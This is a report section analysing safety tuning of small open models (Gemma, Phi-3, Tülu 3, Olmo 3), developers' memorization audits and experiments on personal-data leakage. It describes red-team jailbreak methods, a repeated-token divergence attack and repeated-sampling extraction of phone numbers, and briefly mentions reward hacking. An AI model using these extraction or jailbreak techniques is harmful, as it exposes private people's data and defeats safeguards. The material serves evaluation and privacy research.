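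With PPO, the reward model scores the language model's latest answers, including new kinds of mistake. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so if the model starts to give away phone numbers in a way that no pair contains, the data doesn't penalize that answer. Developers can reduce this problem by building the pairs from the model's own recent answers, or by testing the model and collecting new pairs.

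### The Gemma recipes

Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma models on English example answers from people and language models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model based on human raters' choices. To choose the instruction data, it had a larger model compare a test model's answers with a baseline's, in random order, on prompts that covered safety among other things. It also used a large model as a judge during reinforcement learning to limit reward hacking. This is sensible because text that exploits a flaw in the reward model may not get a high rating from a different model.

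By the second generation, people wrote fewer of the answers, and *Gemma 2* (2024) states that a larger teacher model wrote most of them. The reward model was about ten times the size of the model it was training. Developers can use a reward model this large even for a phone-sized model, because they need it only during training.

Gemma 2 also learned by distillation from the teacher's probabilities. At each position, training minimises

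L = −Σ P_teacher(v | context) × log P_student(v | context)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. Suppose that, asked for Joan's number, the teacher gives 70 percent to "I", as in "I can't", 25 percent to "Sorry" and 5 percent to the digit "5". A single example answer that begins with "I" would teach the student only that "I" is correct. Distillation also teaches it that "Sorry" is a good alternative. But a student that matched this teacher perfectly would start to recite a number 5 percent of the time, so it would inherit the teacher's lapses along with its refusals.

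In a pre-training test, a 2-billion-parameter model distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for one trained from scratch on the same amount of text. The test did not measure safety. During instruction tuning, Gemma 2 also learned by writing its own answers while a teacher model supplied probabilities at each step. This corrects mistakes that the small model makes, which may never occur in the teacher's writing.

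For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind used improved versions of three methods, BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND trains the model to write answers as good as the best of several attempts. If a model refuses 20 percent of the time and a refusal always scores highest, the best of four attempts will be a refusal 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, which makes the quirks of any one of them harder to exploit. WARP averages language models trained in separate reinforcement learning runs.

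For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind added a "thinking mode" in which the model can write out its reasoning before answering. The company's report does not state which reinforcement learning methods it used or whether people supplied the comparisons.

For the other three generations, Google DeepMind removed the same kinds of content from the tuning data as it did for Gemma 3, including personal information and unsafe answers. The filters also remove examples in which a model misidentifies itself, which can easily appear when another company's model wrote the answers. Removing unsafe answers leaves the model fewer bad examples to imitate, but it does not teach the model to refuse unsafe requests.

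Some of the personal data in tuning sets comes from users. For Gemma 2, Google DeepMind took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. People type many kinds of private information into chatbots. OpenAI filtered personal data out of InstructGPT's training prompts so that the model would not learn sensitive details about customers.

Google DeepMind also included training examples in which the model hedges or declines to answer because it lacks the facts, and found that these made its answers more accurate. Such examples could also protect strangers, because a model asked for a phone number it has not learned might otherwise make up one that belongs to somebody else.

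### Phi-3's repeated testing

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft trained a family of models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft went through a "break-fix" cycle several times:

1. The training team gathered safety data, from public sources and from earlier test results.
2. It mixed this data with general data and used it in both instruction tuning and DPO.
3. It ran benchmarks for safety and general quality and chose the most promising versions.
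4. A separate red team, whose job is to attack the model, tried to get harmful answers out of these versions.
5. The team identified the remaining weaknesses and started again with new data.

The red team worked at two skill levels. At the lower level, it asked directly for harmful content, or had GPT-4 play an attacker who kept up a conversation. At the higher level, it used published jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), disguised requests with simple codes, or started with innocent questions and gradually escalated.

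After several rounds, the models gave on average 75 percent fewer harmful answers to prompts the red team had used. The red team's findings had also guided the choice of training data, so the figure may partly reflect how well the models learned to handle familiar attacks. When the red team later tried role-play over several turns on the larger Phi-3.5-MoE, it still obtained sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages it tested.

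Repeated testing and retraining suits direct preference optimization (DPO), since each new weakness can become a new training pair with the harmful answer marked as rejected. However, retraining after release doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, the smallest of which has 8 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, they used a form of DPO that adjusts for answer length. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives the model a fixed reward when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, for example in mathematics, and no reward otherwise.

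Published scores show how the 8-billion-parameter model performed after each training stage. The safety score is the average of six tests. The chat score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges which answer is better.

| Stage | Safety | Chat | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 93.1 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| DPO | 87.2 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
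| Verifiable rewards | 85.5 | 34.5 | 87.6 |

In Lambert and colleagues' recipe, the safety score was highest after instruction tuning. When they left the safety examples out of that stage, the score was only 74.7, while most other skills barely changed. The later stages made the model more useful but lowered its safety score by almost eight points. The largest drop came with DPO, the preference-training stage, even though human feedback is often credited with making models safe. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. The last stage may have lowered safety because it rewards correct answers and following precise instructions, not continued refusal of harmful requests. The KL penalty limits drift only on the requests used in training.

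The Allen Institute also applied the recipe to its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the same three stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025) adds "delta learning" to the preference data for the models that reason before answering. Delta learning is based on the idea that the difference between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than the quality of either one. Developers can therefore pair a decent answer with a deliberately worse one and know in advance which to mark as preferred.

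This fits the DPO formula, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, but it is less obviously suited to safety. If the "worse" answer is the one written by a less capable model, then for a harmful request it may be a clumsy refusal. Training on that pair would teach the model how to refuse more gracefully but not when to refuse.

Other researchers can repeat Olmo 3's tuning because its base model and tuning data are public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the recipe for the first two stages, using about 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs, of which CoCoNot supplied 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs. *WildTrace* (2026), which examines ways to detect whether a text was in a model's tuning data, reports training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through all three stages. In the third stage, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm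 rates each answer against the other seven. Nobody outside Google can repeat Gemma's tuning because the company has not released the data.

### Feedback from models instead of people

In most of these recipes, language models now do work that OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

| Model | Who wrote the example answers | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | People |
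| Gemma 1 | People and models | People, with a larger model as an extra judge |
| Gemma 2 | Mostly a larger model | Human feedback |
| Gemma 3 | A large teacher model | Human feedback, plus automatic checks of code and mathematics |
| Gemma 4 | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | Not restated |
| Phi-3 | Public and in-house sources, some rewritten by GPT-4 | Public and in-house data, labellers unspecified |
| Tülu 3 | People and models, including GPT-4o | Models |
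| Olmo 3 (reasoning version) | Not covered here | Pairs with a planned difference in quality |

When a model supplies the preferences, people mainly write the criteria that the model applies to each pair of answers. This is much cheaper than paying raters, and developers can relabel the whole dataset if they change the criteria. That makes it attractive to developers of small models, who often have small budgets.

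A judge model's mistakes tend to go in the same direction. Forty human raters have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out. If one model scores long answers too highly or fails to flag a harmful request in Welsh, it will probably do so every time, and collecting more labels from it will not help. Microsoft dealt with a similar problem by having its red team check the automatic scores by hand and correct them where necessary.

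A model trained on answers from another company's model also learns that company's judgment about what to refuse. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new answers where the original ones came from a weaker model, including those for one of their large safety datasets, so a model trained on these answers learns to refuse roughly what OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse. But they wrote the answers to 24 fixed prompts by hand, and included each prompt ten times.

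## What developers' own audits and safety reports show

Developers usually test a model before release to see how well the filters and tuning worked. For the first three generations of Gemma, Google DeepMind published results from memorization audits, which measure how often a model reproduces its training text, and safety evaluations, which measure how well its answers follow the company's policies. Outsiders can't repeat the audits because they don't have the training text, so they depend on the figures Google publishes.

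### How the memorization audit works

The auditors take a 100-token passage from the training data and give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt. They compare the 50 tokens the model generates with the last 50 in the passage. If all 50 match, the passage counts as exactly memorized. The memorization rate is the share of tested passages that the model reproduces.

Suppose the first 50 tokens of a passage from the choir's web page end with "Joan Petty, alto,". The model has memorized the passage exactly if it continues with 555 0142 and then correctly gives the next few members' entries.

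A model can also reproduce a passage with a word or two changed. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that stops a model from repeating training text word for word, and proposed counting near-copies as memorization too. Google DeepMind does this in its audits, counting a passage as approximately memorized if the model's continuation is within an edit distance of 10 percent of the original. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If Google counts in tokens, up to five of the continuation's 50 tokens can be wrong.

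The auditors then run the memorized outputs through Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection, a service that searches text for names, e-mail addresses and many other kinds of personal data. It rates each hit as low, medium or high severity. For the first generation, *Gemma* labels high-severity hits "sensitive" and all others "personal". For Gemma 3, a hit of any severity counts as personal. The service ignores context and produces many false hits, so Google thinks its figures are likely overestimates.

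### Results for the first three generations

| Model | Passages tested | Memorization rate | Personal data in memorized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 10,000 documents from each corpus | Similar to PaLM, an older Google model | No high-severity hits, some others (shown only in a chart) |
| Gemma 2 | A uniform sample, size not given | Below 0.1 percent | No high-severity hits, others in 0.00026 percent |
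| Gemma 3 | "A large portion" of the training data | Lower than for earlier Gemma models | No hits |

Gemma 1's measured memorization rate depended heavily on the choice of sample. Google DeepMind had compared its earlier models on text that their training sets shared, and by this method Gemma memorized much less than PaLM. But Gemma's training data overlapped little with PaLM's. When the auditors sampled Gemma's whole training set instead, the two models had similar memorization rates.

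Gemma 2 memorized more from code, wikis and scientific text than from other sources. Its memorization rate was much lower than Gemma 1's. *Gemma 2* states that both generations used the same filtering techniques, so better filtering of personal data can't explain the decline. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) compared the generations again in *VaultGemma* and attribute the decline to changes in architecture and training recipe. None of these audits compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so they do not show how much the filter contributes.

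The Gemma 2 figure of 0.00026 percent is also puzzling. Google DeepMind presents it as the share of memorized data that contains lower-severity personal information. If so, finding even one output with such information would take about 385,000 memorized outputs, and at a memorization rate below 0.1 percent, the auditors would have needed to test at least 385 million passages. The figure seems more likely to be a share of all the passages they tested, since one hit in 385,000 passages would be a plausible result for an audit of this kind.

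Google DeepMind found that the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters memorized text at nearly the same rate, while the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. Counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the memorization rate by about half for Gemma 1, but by a factor of roughly 24 for Gemma 3. An audit that counted only exact copies would therefore have missed more than nine in ten of the passages that Gemma 3 reproduced.

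### What a result of zero can mean

Google DeepMind found no personal information in the memorized outputs of any Gemma 3 model, and concludes that the rate is "below our detection thresholds". How reassuring this is depends on how many memorized outputs there were to check. If n outputs contain no personal data, the highest true share p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is given by

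(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten outputs, p is about 26 percent. Even if a quarter of what the model had memorized contained personal data, a check of ten outputs would find none about one time in twenty. When the number of outputs checked, n, is larger, p is close to 3 ÷ n.

Google DeepMind does not give n for Gemma 3, or the number of passages it tested. The nearest clue is that Sinha and colleagues followed the same method with roughly one million passages. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its closed models, describes a similar audit of over 700,000 documents, which also found no personal information. If the Gemma 3 audit used a million passages, the limit depends on the memorization rate as follows:

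| Memorization rate | Memorized outputs | Highest compatible share with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 100 | 3 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 10 | 26 percent |

In all three cases, no more than about three passages in a million would be both memorized and personal. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, enough for 20 billion passages of 100 tokens, so even this low rate could mean up to about 60,000 such passages. The real number could be zero, but an audit of this size couldn't distinguish zero from several thousand.

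It is a little surprising that the service found nothing, because it flags names regardless of context and so should flag a good deal of ordinary web text, including passages about Marie Curie. Perhaps the model reproduced very few passages, in which case the last row of the table applies, or perhaps most of them were computer code and standard legal text. Google DeepMind could settle this by publishing the number of reproduced passages.

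### What the audit can miss

These limits hold only if the service detects personal data whenever it appears. If it catches only half, every limit doubles. Google says the service is designed for high recall but does not report a measured recall with its audits. Detectors can miss a large share of personal data.

The service may also miss the same personal data as the filter if both rely on similar patterns. Google DeepMind doesn't disclose which tools it used to remove personal data before training. If the filter missed Joan's number because the webmaster had written it out in words, the service would probably miss it again when the model reproduced it. The notice about her illness could also get past both. A better check would use a different kind of detector, or have people read a sample of the memorized outputs.

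Another problem is that the audit looks for long copies, while much personal data is short. If the model writes Joan's number correctly but invents the rest of the members' list, the continuation differs from the original by far more than 10 percent, so it doesn't count as memorized and the auditors never check it for personal data. If the model has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, it gets all seven digits right about 48 percent of the time, as calculated earlier, but all 50 tokens only 0.5 percent of the time. The test can also count a near-copy as memorized when it has the names right but the number wrong.

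For Gemma 1, the auditors prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, so the test covered only the beginnings of documents and not, for example, a number at the bottom of a long page.

*Gemma* calls this kind of test a reasonable upper bound on memorization, since an attacker rarely has the exact opening of a training document. That is a fair point about strangers looking for any data they can extract, but someone looking for Joan's number might well have the opening, because the choir's page is or was public. They can also try longer prompts, paraphrases and direct questions.

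Google also tested a "divergence attack" on Gemini, which fills the model's context with a single token repeated many times. This sometimes makes the model abandon its usual behaviour and write unrelated text. Google sent 3,750 such prompts, using 125 different tokens. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59 percent of the time, and roughly 0.2 percent of the resulting text matched training data, or about four outputs. Google describes the matches as often boilerplate code or web content. The attack needs no knowledge of the training data, whereas the published Gemma audits only prompt the model with known openings of training texts. Although Google's test produced few matches, somebody with a downloaded model could run the attack millions of times.

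### Published safety scores

To judge the behaviour of the updated version of Gemma 1, Google DeepMind had people compare its answers with those of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on about 400 prompts testing basic safety. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma won 51.5 percent of the comparisons, tied 23.9 percent and lost the rest. Its score is 63.5 percent if each tie counts as half a win. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 60.1 percent on the same measure.

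Gemma 2 was tested against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 57.5, 57.8 and 55 percent. The smallest did about as well as the largest, which suggests that a model small enough to run on a phone can learn to handle this kind of prompt. However, all the prompts were single questions, so the results don't show how the models respond when an attacker keeps the conversation going.

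These percentages depend on the opponent. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1 scored 63.5 percent against Mistral but 42.8 percent against GPT-4o. The percentages also don't measure how often either model gave a harmful answer, because a model that gives dangerous instructions half of the time can still beat one that always gives them.

Google DeepMind also ran standard benchmarks on Gemma and Mistral 7B. RealToxicity and ToxiGen measure the average toxicity of a model's output, so lower scores are better. BBQ contains questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of guessing from a stereotype. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

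| Test | Better score | Mistral 7B | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | Lower | 8.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| ToxiGen | Lower | 61.8 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 39.3 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Higher | 97.5 | 59.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | Higher | 84.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Higher | 48.5 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 50.3 |

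Mistral 7B had the worst score on ToxiGen but the best on ambiguous BBQ questions. Between the two generations, the smallest Gemma improved greatly on BBQ but became more toxic on both toxicity tests. Newer models are evidently not safer in every respect, and averaging these tests would hide the differences. The benchmarks also leave out much of what safety tuning is for, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon or to give out a private person's telephone number.

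The violation rate would be more informative because it is the share of harmful requests that get a policy-violating answer. Google DeepMind measures it by giving the model many synthetic adversarial requests and having people label the answers. The policies for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 covered revealing identifying information, so this is the one published evaluation that could show whether safety tuning protects personal data. But Google DeepMind published no rates. It only describes Gemma 2's as "significantly lower overall" and Gemma 3's as "significantly low overall", with no breakdown by policy.

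### Gemma 4

For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind reports "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models, "minimal policy violations" at every model size, and few unjustified refusals. It gives no figures. An improvement can't be judged without a starting point. A drop in the violation rate from 20 percent to 10 and a drop from 0.2 percent to 0.1 would both be reductions by half, but in the first case the model would still answer one harmful request in ten. The 75 percent reduction that Microsoft reported for Phi-3, quoted on its own, can't be judged for the same reason.

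What counts as "minimal" also depends on how hard the testers try to elicit violations. *Gemini 2.5* includes results from automated red teaming, in which other Gemini models act as attackers and learn from their successes. The rates for dangerous content ranged from 24.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 43.5 percent for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are high because the attackers were looking for weaknesses, so they aren't comparable with an ordinary violation rate. According to the Gemma 4 model card, the model went through the same safety evaluations as Google's proprietary Gemini models. If those included red teaming, Google has similar figures for Gemma 4 but has not published them.

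The Gemma 4 report has no section on memorization either. Pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's, so the memorization rate may well have stayed low, but that is a guess. The claim about minimal violations doesn't address whether the model reproduces personal data, because the policies Google DeepMind lists no longer cover revealing identifying information. The only relevant information is the statement that automated tools filtered out some personal data.

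### The EU training-data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the Gemma 4 family. It fills a gap in the technical report by listing human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. So human judgments, or at least data about them, still played some part in tuning Gemma 4. The summary also lists the Gemini 3 models as a source of synthetic training data.

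Google writes that it trains AI models on data from people who use its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", with consent where the law requires it. The wording is general and doesn't show how many chats went into Gemma 4. Chats can contain personal data that was never on the public web. For example, someone might describe a neighbour's illness while asking how to help her, and the neighbour would have no way of knowing. Google DeepMind filters "certain personal information" from its tuning data, but a memorization audit of the pre-trained model, like the one for Gemma 1, can't detect what a model learns during later tuning.

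The summary does not mention removing personal data. This is weak evidence that Google neglected it, because the model card and the technical report both describe filtering out personal data. The form's headings on data processing cover copyright opt-outs and illegal content, but not personal data specifically. Google left the optional space for other information about data processing empty.

In the summary's field for "most relevant domain names crawled", Google describes public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors but doesn't name any. Joan Petty could not tell from this whether the choir's website was among them. Google also describes a setting, Google-Extended, that lets web publishers control whether certain Gemini models train on their pages. The description does not mention Gemma, and Joan would need the choir's webmaster to use the setting for her.

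### Developers' reasons for publishing less

In the Gemma 3 report, Google DeepMind argues that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. It therefore ran a "streamlined" set of tests, balancing safety testing against development speed. It also expects the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models are already available.

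This is a reasonable argument about dangerous knowledge. If a large model can't help someone make a biological weapon, a much smaller one trained in a similar way probably can't either. The argument is weaker for refusals and memorization, because each model has its own weights and tuning. A small model may answer a harmful request that a larger one would refuse. The comparison with other open models doesn't help Joan at all, because Gemma giving out her number would harm her just as much even if another company's model is more powerful.

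Google also has methodological reasons. It keeps the prompts for its internal release tests from the teams that develop the models, so that they can't tune a model to the test. It updates the prompts as risks change, which makes strict comparisons between model generations difficult. Google DeepMind avoided direct comparisons between Gemma 3 and other companies' models on general benchmarks because testing conditions differ. Publishing the memorized passages could also expose the people the audit is meant to protect.

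These are good reasons to keep prompts and passages private, but they do not apply to totals and rates, which would not reveal a prompt or identify anyone. Google could publish how many passages it tested, how many the model reproduced and how many the detector flagged, as well as the violation rate and the rate of unjustified refusals. It already publishes violation rates from red teaming for Gemini, which it can still change after release, unlike downloaded copies of Gemma.

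## Training experiments on repetition, removal and leakage of personal data

An audit of a finished model shows how much it memorized but not why. To find out why, researchers need to know exactly what text the model was trained on. Ideally, they also train several models that differ in only one respect. That is expensive, so they mostly use small models or briefly fine-tune an existing one.

### What makes a model memorize a passage

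Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how model size, repetition and prompt length affect memorization. They mostly used GPT-Neo, a family of existing models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, because its training text, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They chose passages that occur in the Pile between two and about 900 times, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

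Memorization increased with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the Pile, and prompt length. A model with ten times as many parameters memorized an extra 19 percent of the passages. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but did so much more often as the number of copies grew. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token one.

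These rates are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7 percent of passages and the smallest 4 percent when given prompts of 950 tokens. Some of these passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen them. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. It completed about 6 percent of the repeated passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, so GPT-Neo had memorized most of the passages it completed.

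One part of the study compared 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text. Other researchers had trained them on a web corpus called C4, with and without deduplication. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut the memorization rate from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, perhaps because the software had missed some copies. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that near-copies can also cause memorization. Joan's number could therefore still be at risk if the choir page exists in several slightly different versions.

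Model size is a poor guide to memorization when models are trained on different data. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had deduplicated their training data, which only partly overlapped with the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the limited overlap explained the result.

Small models need many repetitions to learn long passages word for word. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures before it could recall much of a text exactly. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters were trained on 200 documents up to six times and memorized fewer than 1 percent of them on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models memorized 47 and 67 percent.

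Personal details are much shorter than documents, and small models do reproduce some of them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile, with 483 real e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from the training text. Given the text that came before each one, the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7 percent exactly and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 13.6 percent. The larger model reproduced only 3.3 percent of the telephone numbers in full, but got the area code right for 19.7 percent. An area code is easier to guess from context, so the model may not have memorized the ones it got right.

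### How repeated attempts change the picture

Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. Most chatbots instead pick at random among the probable tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes.

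Suppose the model gives six of the seven digits in Joan's number a probability of 95 percent each. For the remaining digit, it gives the correct one 30 percent and a wrong one 40 percent. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong digit, so a test that relies on it would report that the model has not memorized the number. With random sampling, the chance of getting the whole number in one attempt is 0.95⁶ × 0.3, or about 22 percent. If q is the chance of success in one attempt, the number of attempts n needed to succeed at least once with probability p is

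n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

With q at 22 percent, ten attempts are enough for a 90 percent chance of success. The tester can calculate q from the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens, without making any attempts.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron e-mails, a large set of company messages in the Pile. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages with greedy decoding and 9.04 percent with sampling and unlimited attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The difference between the two methods was larger for bigger models and for text with more copies.

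Greedy decoding can overstate the risk when someone makes only a few attempts. Hayes and colleagues also counted only the passages that the 2.8-billion-parameter model had at least an even chance of producing within a given number of attempts. This count took more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy result. An ordinary user is therefore less likely to see memorized text than a greedy test suggests, while a patient attacker with a downloaded copy is more likely to.

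With enough attempts, a model could also produce the right text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with e-mails the model had not been trained on. Only 0.3 percent of these had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing in 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. Luck matters more for a telephone number, since a model that generated seven digits at random would have about a 5 percent chance of producing Joan's number in that many attempts. It would also produce almost half a million wrong numbers, so the attacker would need another way to recognise hers.

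The two methods can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B reproduced more text than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but less with repeated sampling, so a developer who relied on the greedy test would have chosen GPT-Neo 1.3B, even though it leaked more under repeated sampling.

### What this means for small models

A small model is less likely to memorize any given passage, partly because it has less capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates that a model can memorize between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model can hold at most about a billion bits. Seven random digits take up about 23 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten million), so the model could hold 20 to 40 million telephone numbers if it stored only the digits, without the owners' names or anything else. This capacity is tiny compared with the training text,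 but Joan's number would easily fit within it.

Developers also train small models on a lot of text for their size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the 27-billion-parameter version on about 520. In a larger training set, the same number of copies of a passage can lead to less memorization, which *Hubble* (2025) calls dilution. Its core experiment tested this by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens, with and without a set of inserted texts.

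But more text also contains more people's details, and more copies of them if deduplication is imperfect. If a model is trained on four times as many passages and is half as likely to memorize each one, it will memorize twice as many in total, provided it has the capacity. Joan's details are less likely to be memorized at the lower rate, but the total number of people affected could still rise.

### What happens when developers remove personal data

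In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, the Enron e-mails and reviews of healthcare providers. To test removal directly, they trained two models with 774 million parameters each, one on the original court cases and the other on a copy that masked 21 kinds of identifying detail, including names.

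| Test on the court cases | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the personal details that came out in about 4 million tokens of free-running text | 23% | 0% |
| Correct guesses at a masked name, given the sentence around it | 18% | 0% |
| Correct choices from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |

A random choice from 100 candidates would also be right 1 percent of the time. These near-perfect results may overstate how well masking works, because Lukas and colleagues appear to have used the same two recognisers, Flair and Presidio, both to mask the text and to decide what counted as personal data. If so, personal details that both tools missed stayed in the training text and were never counted as leaks.

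Lukas and colleagues cite a recogniser that found 97 percent of the names in clinical records but only 80 percent of the care unit numbers. By a rough calculation, if the missed details leaked at the same 23 percent rate as in the original text, the model would reveal about 0.7 percent of all the names and 4.6 percent of the unit numbers. That would still be a large improvement over no masking, and it fits their conclusion that scrubbing reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

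They also tested whether an attacker could tell which sentences had been in the training data. Given a training sentence and an unseen one, the attack identified the training sentence 96 percent of the time for the original model and 82 percent for the masked one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the masked model had still memorized much of the text around the masks. In Joan's case, that text could include the post office and the illness.

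Masking also made the model worse at predicting unseen text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 9 for the original model and 16 for the masked one, though much of the gap disappears if personal details are left out of the comparison.

The experiment removed personal data far more thoroughly than the filters used for Dolma and similar corpora, which leave names in place. Its results are good evidence that removing a detail from the training data protects it, but they don't show how well those narrower filters work.

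### How removing one person's data can expose another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that removing personal data can have side effects. They inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on it. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts from unrelated web pages and searched its output for the inserted addresses.

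Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had leaked, then fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the remaining text. Given the same prompts, the new model leaked addresses that the first had not. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused new ones to leak. To rule out chance, they retrained the model five times without deleting anything, and these models leaked fewer distinct addresses than the ones trained after a deletion.

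They argue that the original model was already close to producing the new addresses. It had assigned them nearly the same probability as the addresses it revealed, and a higher probability than those that never appeared. Suppose that, after some prompt, the model gives Joan's e-mail address a 40 percent chance and Alan's 30 percent. If greedy decoding produces Joan's address every time, Alan's appears only after the developer removes hers.

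If this is all that happens, deleting Joan's address mainly reveals an existing risk, because random sampling would already have produced Alan's address in about three attempts out of ten. Borkar and colleagues used only greedy decoding for the deletion tests, so they can't tell how much the risk increased. Hayes and colleagues' method could measure this by comparing the probability of Alan's address before and after the deletion.

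Another of their experiments is more encouraging for filtering. They trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them, and sampled from each at random. The model trained on all the addresses revealed about 7.5 times as many of the first tenth as the model trained only on that tenth. Removing most of the personal data may therefore also make the rest less likely to leak. A pre-training filter does something closer to this than to deleting a few people's addresses on request.

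Borkar and colleagues also found that an address the model didn't reveal at first could come out after further training on similar text. They call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses in their experiments. They identified 177 such addresses. When they repeated the later training without text containing the names in those addresses, all but ten stayed hidden. The effect also occurred in Gemma 2B but was weaker in the smaller versions of GPT-2. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on company e-mails might therefore make it reveal an address from its pre-training data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) also warns that failing to recover information from a model doesn't show that the information is gone.

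It is less clear how far the results on removal apply to pre-training. The proposed mechanism doesn't depend on fine-tuning, since any model can have a second most probable address, and earlier research found a similar effect in image classifiers. But Borkar and colleagues put addresses into every passage, many of them from the same few companies, so similar addresses competed constantly. Ordinary web text has fewer and more varied addresses, which may well weaken the effect. I expect some of it to remain in pre-training, but these experiments can't show how much.

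### What tuning memorizes and whether RLHF removes it

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, followed training examples through each stage of tuning. They used Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, and about 6,500 short Python programs written by a larger model. They inserted invented file paths containing a person's name, such as "MeganCollins", into some of the programs. They counted an example as memorized if the model's completion was within 10 percent of the original and the completion from a control model not trained on that example was not.

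How much the model memorized depended on where in training the examples appeared. The table also includes tests of identity preference optimization (IPO), a method closely related to DPO, on two Gemma models.

| Use of the examples | Whole examples memorized | File paths with names reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
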